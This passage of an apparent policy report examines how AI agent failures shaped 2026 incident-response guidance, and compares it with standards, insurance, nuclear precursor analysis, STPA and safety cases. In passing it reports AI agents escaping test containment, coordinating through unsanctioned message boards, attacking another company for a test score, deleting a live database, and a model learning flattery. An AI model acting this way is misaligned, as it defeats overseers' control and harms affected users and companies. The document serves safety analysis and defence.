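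Accident investigators usually name the accident that prompted a recommendation. The introduction and definitions in the Key Practices don't mention any company or particular failure, so the argument that AI failures influenced the document has to rely on its timing and content.

The timing suggests that the Hugging Face incident may have shaped the Key Practices. The White House was monitoring the incident by July 23, according to a report at the time, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). On August 24, Mehta (2026) wrote in *Out of Bounds* that the incident had exposed deep flaws in the developers' cybersecurity and the government's oversight of AI. The Key Practices came out less than two months later.

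But some of the work had begun long before July 2026. In July 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) called for emergency protocols in case people could no longer constrain an autonomous AI system. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked for comments on the security of AI agents. At a workshop in May, NIST said it planned to write recommendations for responding to AI misuse and malfunctions.

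Several of the recommendations also have earlier sources.

| Recommendation | Failure it resembles | Where the idea appeared earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents only the access they need | Amazon Kiro's outage and PocketOS's deleted data | Among the most common requests to NIST by March 2026 |
| Monitor agents as they work | Anthropic's unnoticed intrusions | Also among the most common requests |
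| Rehearse the response to a failure | OpenAI's decision of June 27 | Exercises that In-Q-Tel had already run |
| Verify containment before restarting | The second message board | Ordinary practice after a cyberattack |
| Confine agents to intended channels of communication | Both message boards | Not among the most common requests |

The requests come from Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises the responses to the January notice. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, had been running practice emergencies and warned in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that few organisations were prepared for AI failures.

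The last row is the most likely case of real influence. Before OpenAI's disclosures, agents cooperating without permission were an unusual worry, at least among the people who wrote to NIST. OWASP's December list has an entry on communication between agents, but it mainly concerns outsiders who read or forge the messages.

The scope of the guidance also changed. In May, NIST planned to focus on incidents that cause harm, particularly to national security and public safety. The October document concentrates on training and testing, and covers agents that break out of their limits without harming anybody. The public had learned to worry about exactly this kind of failure over the summer. The failures probably affected the timing and focus of the guidance, but its basic security advice would have been much the same without them.

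Other similarities are weak evidence. The NSA's press release gives three examples of what can go wrong: unsanctioned network activity, data leaving for unauthorised systems, and agents breaking into computers. OpenAI's disclosures include all three. According to Kennedy, its agents used a German software wiki as another message board and uploaded 53 user-supplied images to outside hosting sites, in addition to attacking Hugging Face. But these are common kinds of computer intrusion, and a security agency would very likely have listed them anyway.

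Kennedy attributes the summer's incidents more to badly prepared tests than to the models' abilities, and notes that Meta and Google also gave models internet access by mistake. He also concludes that a model's written instructions are not a security boundary. The Key Practices are consistent with this, recommending both clear instructions about the limits of a task and technical controls that should still work if the agent ignores those instructions.

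### What about the victims?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is only partly fair, because the agencies do say that developers should coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face if it had suspected whose agents were attacking it.

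But the guidance is for the organisations that run the agents. A victim can't shut down somebody else's test or read its logs, and may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. Because the practices are voluntary, victims also can't be sure that a developer will tell them what happened, or how soon.

SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, offers victims a checklist based on nine points of failure in an incident. Companies can use it to check whether their response plan covers a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their own customers. They can also check whether they could continue their investigation if their AI provider refused to process the evidence. The checklist is useful preparation, but it can't oblige a developer to respond.

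### Revising the general guide

Most security teams don't train frontier models and will look first to NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61. At the May workshop, Nelson (2026) presented possible changes to the guide in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. More than 400 people attended, and in the autumn NIST published a report on their views, Internal Report (IR) 8621.

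NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, explains that IR 8621 covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists the work that NIST intends to do or explore:

- update its incident-response guidelines, including SP 800-61;
- develop resources to help model developers prepare;
- improve monitoring, the collection of evidence and the sharing of information;
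- clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

The bulletin gives no date for the revision. Its list of responsibilities also leaves out people with no connection to the AI system that harmed them, the gap Parnes complains about.

The revision won't cover every AI failure if SP 800-61 remains a guide to cybersecurity. The Key Practices explain that a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident is caused by an AI system. The Hugging Face intrusion was both. However, an agent may cause a control incident without attacking any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine in an unauthorised way. A security team following the usual procedures might not know that it was responsible for handling such an incident.

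In the bulletin, NIST gives a federal directive, not a failure, as the reason for the workshop and report. It links to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was published a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

### How voluntary standards gain force

Ignoring a voluntary standard can still hurt a company in court. In an American negligence case, an injured person has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. A lawyer could offer the Key Practices as evidence of what reasonable care involves, and ask why a developer gave its agent access that the task didn't require. The jury could treat a departure from the guidance as a sign of carelessness but would not have to, and a company that followed the guidance could still lose.

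A company also can't count on being excused because its competitors take the same risks. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If frontier developers all ignored the Key Practices, a court could similarly decide that they were all careless.

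Legislators can give a standard a more definite legal effect. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one. California's SB 53 lets the state accept federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules.

A contract can make a standard binding without any new law. If a hospital's contract requires its software supplier to follow the Key Practices, a supplier that doesn't follow them breaches the contract, and the hospital doesn't have to prove what a reasonable company would have done. This works best when the requirements are precise, because the parties could easily disagree about whether the supplier had limited network access "where possible".

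Governments can do the same on a larger scale through their purchasing contracts. NIST wrote SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive information, as a set of recommendations. The US Defense Department then put it into its contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. The NSA calls the new AI guidance particularly crucial for defenders of military and defence-industry networks, so a similar contract clause would be an easy next step.

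Judges and customers can use a standard in these ways only if it is public. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Are insurers pooling AI losses?

Insurers could enforce a standard by charging more to companies that ignore it or refusing to cover them. The Hartford company did this for boilers, with a standard it wrote using evidence from its inspections and its list of explosions.

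AI insurers don't seem to have anything comparable yet. Many American insurers use policy wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, and since January 2026 Verisk has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Exclusions are an understandable response to a risk that insurers can't price, but they also slow down learning, because a business with no cover for AI failures has little reason to tell its insurer about one.

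Some companies sell AI insurance. Since 2018, Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford company, has insured businesses against AI systems that perform worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 in 2025 and links insurance to certification under it. This combination of inspection and insurance is close to the Hartford model. Whether it reduces failures will depend partly on how much the start-up learns from claims and whether it shares what it learns.

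Insurers already pool data on other kinds of losses. Verisk collects claims records from many insurers for common types of cover, such as car and home insurance. Seven large insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to combine their data on cyberattacks. There seems to be no similar pool for AI losses, though some may be recorded in the cyber data under other headings.

A pool would be especially valuable if it recorded exposure, which the public databases do not. An insurer can require customers to disclose how many tasks their agents carry out, as a car insurer asks how far a customer drives. It could then calculate, for example, how many database deletions its customers suffered per million agent tasks. The results would describe only insured companies, which may be more careful than the rest, but they would still be a better guide to failure rates than counts of newspaper articles.

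### Slower than the models

A new ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. National bodies have to agree to start the project, experts draft the text, and members comment and vote on it at several stages.

| Document | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ISO standard | Proposal | Publication | About 3 years |
| ISO/IEC 25870, on incident reports | OECD's request, spring 2025 | Target of October 2027 | About 2½ years |
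| EU logging standard | Commission's request, May 2023 | Unfinished in June 2026 | More than 3 years |
| SP 800-61, third revision | Public draft, April 2024 | April 2025 | 1 year |
| Key Practices | OpenAI's disclosure, July 21, 2026 | October 16, 2026 | 87 days |

The dates for SP 800-61 come from the publication record in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The one-year figure understates how long the revision took, because it leaves out the work before the draft. The previous version had been in use since August 2012, before companies sold anything resembling today's agents.

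OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by June 2026. A committee that began an ordinary ISO standard when GPT-5 came out would expect to publish it in 2028. By then, few people would still use the models whose failures prompted it. A requirement to limit an agent's permissions would still make sense because it applies whichever model runs the agent, but a list of phrases that trick a particular model may be useless within months.

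The Key Practices show that agencies can move much faster when they don't need the agreement of dozens of national bodies. The 87 days are not quite comparable with the other times, since NIST had already planned some of the work. Working this fast also meant leaving difficult questions, such as severity scores, for later. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing implementation details, so the guidance will need regular revision.

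It is unclear who will do that work. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the small government division responsible for assessing new AI systems had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The description fits the NIST centre that helped write the Key Practices.

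## Can past failures protect against new ones?

Whoever revises the Key Practices will be working from the failures of models that companies have largely stopped using. Developers also fix the failures they know about, so the next model's failures will tend to be ones that nobody has recorded. New abilities create new ways to fail. A list of AI failures from 2024 would not have included hundreds of agents joining an attack through a message board, because the agents of that time could hardly have done it. Tests based on old failures may also mislead, since a company can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

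### Causes that outlast a model

Some causes of failure last much longer than others. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) divides the causes of an accident into three levels. The table applies these levels to the incident in which a Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's data.

| Level | What it covers | The loss of PocketOS's data |
|---|---|---|
| Events | What directly led to the loss | The agent deleted the live database and its backups |
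| Conditions | The faults that made those events possible | A token meant for managing domains also allowed deletion |
| Systemic factors | Why the organisation allowed those conditions | Not established; perhaps nobody had to check what the token allowed |

According to Leveson, the events in an accident are usually unique to it, but the conditions behind them recur in similar settings and the systemic factors recur throughout an industry. A new model mainly changes the events. The PocketOS token would have been just as dangerous if a later model or a careless employee had used it, and excessive permissions had contributed to the Kiro outage at Amazon four months earlier. Badly specified goals have also persisted across several models. In 2025, GPT-4o apparently learned to flatter people because its training rewarded their approval. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company in pursuit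 of a test score.

The longest-lasting causes of failure are also the vaguest. Leveson's systemic factors include complacency and production pressure, which could appear in almost any accident report and are hard to test for. Permissions are more useful because an engineer can check them whichever model is running. But a sensible permission can become outdated. Letting agents use OpenAI's package service was reasonable as long as they couldn't break into it. A company therefore needs to review its old permissions whenever it installs a stronger model.

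### Learning from disasters that haven't happened

Engineers could study boiler explosions because most people and most boilers survived each one. Some possible AI failures would give people much less chance to learn. If an AI system helped somebody release an engineered virus, or took control in a way that people could never reverse, an investigation would come too late to prevent the harm. Preventing such disasters requires safety methods that don't depend on one happening first.

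Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because they can't wait for meltdowns to find out which faults are dangerous. They instead study *accident precursors*, which are events and faults that left a plant closer than usual to damaging its reactor core. Some are near misses, and others are hazards, such as a backup generator that was broken for months but wasn't needed during that time.

In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, but the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. A review group had recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse accident precursors. An inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident then called for a systematic study of operating experience across the industry. The NRC's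 *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the programme it set up to do this.

Nuclear plant operators must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Reviewers compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discard about 85 percent of the reports. Analysts study the rest, if necessary with a mathematical model of the plant. They set the model to match what went wrong, then calculate how likely the remaining protections were to fail too.

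Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of a plant's two backup generators was broken for three months. During that time there was a 1 percent chance that the plant would lose outside power, a 2 percent chance that the other generator would then fail, and a 5 percent chance that the operators could not restore power in time. If these failures are independent, the probability of core damage was

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

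If both generators had been working, the first would also have had to fail. If it too had a 2 percent chance of failing, the probability would have been only 1 in 5 million. The broken generator added almost 1 in 100,000 to the probability. The NRC's threshold for this type of precursor is 1 in a million, so the fault would easily qualify, even though the plant never lost power.

Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports in 2024, of which 24 needed analysis and nine proved to be precursors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified a tenth precursor from an inspection finding about a fault that no event report had covered. There were 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, fewer than in any previous ten-year period of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, carried about 65 percent of the total risk, so a simple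 count would have been a poor guide to the danger.

Precursors also give the NRC something to study in years without serious events. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) records that no event at a commercial nuclear plant was serious enough to count as an "abnormal occurrence" in fiscal year 2025. Serious events were more common in earlier decades. In 1975, an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling. The NRC estimates a 40 percent probability that this would have led to core damage.

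AI developers can't copy the NRC's calculation yet. The parts of a nuclear plant behave in fairly well-understood ways, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's misbehaviour might lead to a catastrophe. A developer could make a cruder comparison by asking which safeguards were still in place in each incident. In May, an agent failed to break into OpenAI's package service. By June 27, agents had administrator access to it, so OpenAI depended largely on its staff to stop the run. This is enough to rank June 27 as more serious without putting a number on either event.

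Precursors can only warn of disasters that build up gradually. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies Leveson's ideas to loss of control over AI, argues that even sudden disasters follow earlier failures in systems and processes. This is probably true, but investigators who look for earlier failures will usually find some, and people may not have been able to recognise them as warnings at the time. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm might leave no precursors in its behaviour, though there might still be some in how its developer had tested it.

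### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Rental cars once brought the ferries in Washington State to a standstill. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. A car parked on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the devices disabled the rental cars and nobody could drive them ashore. A list of failed components would not help prevent this, because the cars and the ferries had all worked as designed.

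AI agents are prone to this kind of accident because they combine tools in ways their designers did not plan. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in its user's calendar. When the user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to make room and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The calendar and email tools both work correctly. An agent with 20 tools has 6,840 possible sequences of three different tools (20 × 19 × 18), and a failure history will never cover more than a few of them.

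This is a good objection to a database that files each incident under the part that failed, but a weaker one to a full investigation, which can also examine design and management. The immediate causes of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 were faulty sensors and a badly designed automatic system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises the underlying problems that the US House of Representatives found: Boeing was under financial pressure to compete with Airbus, made faulty assumptions about how pilots would perform, concealed problems and had too much influence over its own oversight. A company that has never built an aircraft could learn from these findings. The outside investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, had no mandate to examine most questions of this kind.

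Even the best investigation explains only the combination of circumstances that occurred. Engineers need a different method to find dangerous combinations that haven't caused an accident yet.

### Looking for hazards before an accident

*Hazard analysis*, a systematic search for hazards, requires a description of the system and its surroundings but no accident record. In the older methods, engineers typically examine how each part of a system could fail. This works better for a boiler than for software, which doesn't wear out and can cause harm by doing what its developers intended.

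Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) states that accidents often occur when the controller has an incorrect picture of the process. The misleading dose reading on the Therac-25's console in Tyler gave the operator such a picture.

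The analysis has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out in a diagram:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause those unsafe commands, or stop a safe command from having its intended effect.

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are its leading advocates, however, and in 2026 Leveson said scientific evaluations of the new methods were only beginning. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to wider use, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA is cheap. Engineers now use language models for some of the work, but these tools can be hazardous too. The paper applies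 STPA to one such tool and finds that it might email a report with unresolved errors or fail to log a request to its language model.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. It wants to avoid paying the wrong people or losing a supplier because nobody paid. The finance manager instructs the agent, and the agent sends commands to a payment system connected to the bank. The agent receives invoices, delivery records and the bank's confirmations as feedback. Its main command is to pay an invoice, which could be unsafe in four ways.

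| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | A valid invoice goes unpaid, and the supplier stops deliveries | The payment system alerts a person three days before the due date |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | A forged email changes a supplier's bank details, and the agent pays the forger | The payment system rejects a new account until a person has phoned the supplier |
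| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays for goods that never arrive | The payment system requires a delivery record |
| The payments stop too soon or continue too long | Monthly payments continue after a contract ends | Every series of payments has an end date and a maximum total |

The last step is to look for causes. For example, the agent might pay an invoice twice because the bank was slow to confirm the first payment and the agent treated the missing confirmation as a failure. Nothing has broken, since the bank may take that long on a busy day and retrying is normally sensible. The payment system can prevent the loss by refusing to pay the same invoice number twice. The designers can find this problem before anybody loses money, though a failure history that included Paul and Nandy's agent, which retried a request all weekend, would help them know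 where to look.

Doshi and colleagues would turn the resulting requirements into rules that separate software enforces before the agent can use a tool. The rules would always forbid some actions, require others, allow some automatically and make the rest subject to a person's approval. The payment agent might pay a known supplier automatically if the invoice matched an order, but ask about anything unusual. It shouldn't ask too often, because people start to ignore constant requests for approval.

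Doshi and colleagues tried their rules on a mathematical model of the calendar agent. A program that searched the model for violations quickly found ways to leak private data, but it found none once the rules were added. This guarantee applies only to the model and depends on someone having labelled the private data correctly. They had not yet built the software that would enforce such rules on a real agent.

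### Where a safety case can go wrong

After the hazard analysis, somebody has to show that the system meets the requirements. They can do this in a safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. For the payment agent, the main claim might be that fraud will cost the company no more than $10,000 a year. Supporting claims might be that the agent can pay only accounts on an approved list, that only staff can change the list, and that the payment system enforces a spending limit. Each supporting claim would need evidence, such as test results.

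Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls. They worry that AI developers may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public.

The commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 have been criticised for concentrating on extreme harm by malicious users. Ordinary uses also deserve analysis, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. But hazards depend on where people use a system, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all of its future uses. A company that uses the model to build a payment agent knows that use but little about how the model works, so neither can do the whole analysis alone.

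Bloomfield and Rushby argue that random testing and staged attacks provide very little confidence. Engineers can't reach the very low failure rates that aviation demands by applying everyday methods more diligently. They recommend *guards*, which are simple, well-tested programs that check what the AI system does. They write that relying on adjustments to the model itself "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They found no mention of guards in the company and government frameworks they examined. This criticism applies less now that the Key Practices recommend technical controls.

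Guards work best when checking an action is much easier than choosing it. A program can easily enforce a spending limit, but judging whether a chatbot's advice is too flattering is harder. A company might use a second AI model for such judgements, but this may provide less protection than it expects. If two models each miss 1 percent of forged invoices, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But models that have learned from similar data may miss many of the same invoices. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against assuming that failures are independent.

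A safety case can also encourage complacency. Leveson recounts that after a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, an official report found that the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangerous features. To counter this bias, Bloomfield and Rushby have the writers of a safety case record *defeaters*, which are specific doubts about its argument, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

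### Failures as evidence against an assumption

A failure history can raise doubts that the people writing a safety case didn't think of. Suppose the payment company assumes that only staff can change its list of approved accounts, then reads about another company whose agent changed a supplier's bank details with a tool meant for correcting addresses. This one case refutes the assumption that an agent needs explicit permission to edit the list in order to change it, even if many payments have gone well. The company should check whether its own agent has a similar tool, restrict it if so, and look for other ways the agent could change the list.

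Real failures have disproved assumptions that safety measures relied on. Waymo's cars could ask a human assistant about a school bus, but this made them safer only if the assistant answered correctly. In January 2026, an assistant answered incorrectly. OpenAI relied on its test machines being isolated, but in May its agents showed that they could exchange messages through the package service.

Aviation accidents also suggest that assumptions deserve close attention. Bloomfield and Rushby blame flawed safety requirements for modern aircraft accidents, and attribute none to systems that failed to meet their requirements. The designers of the 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Leveson finds that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions behind a design, and recommends identifying and monitoring those assumptions. A new model or tool would be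 a good reason to recheck the assumptions behind the payment agent. An old model's failure can therefore still be useful if the new model's safety case relies on the same assumption that failed before.

An absence of reported failures is much weaker evidence. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that its agent never pays fake invoices or pays about five a year. If only 2 percent of these mistakes come to light, an unsafe agent has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a year without a reported failure (e^(−5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.90). After such a year, the probability that the agent is safe would be

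0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.53

The clean record has raised the probability that the agent is safe by only 3 percentage points. If 90 percent of the mistakes were reported, an unsafe agent would have about a 1 percent chance of a clean year, and the same record would raise the probability to 99 percent. Even with perfect reporting, people must use a system a great deal before a clean record provides much evidence about very rare failures, as the calculations for driverless cars showed.

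A reporting rate of 2 percent is plausible, since the FDA once learned of an even smaller share of serious device failures in hospitals. The payment company can improve its rate by checking a random sample of payments against its orders. It can also send its agent fake invoices and see whether anybody notices when the agent pays them.
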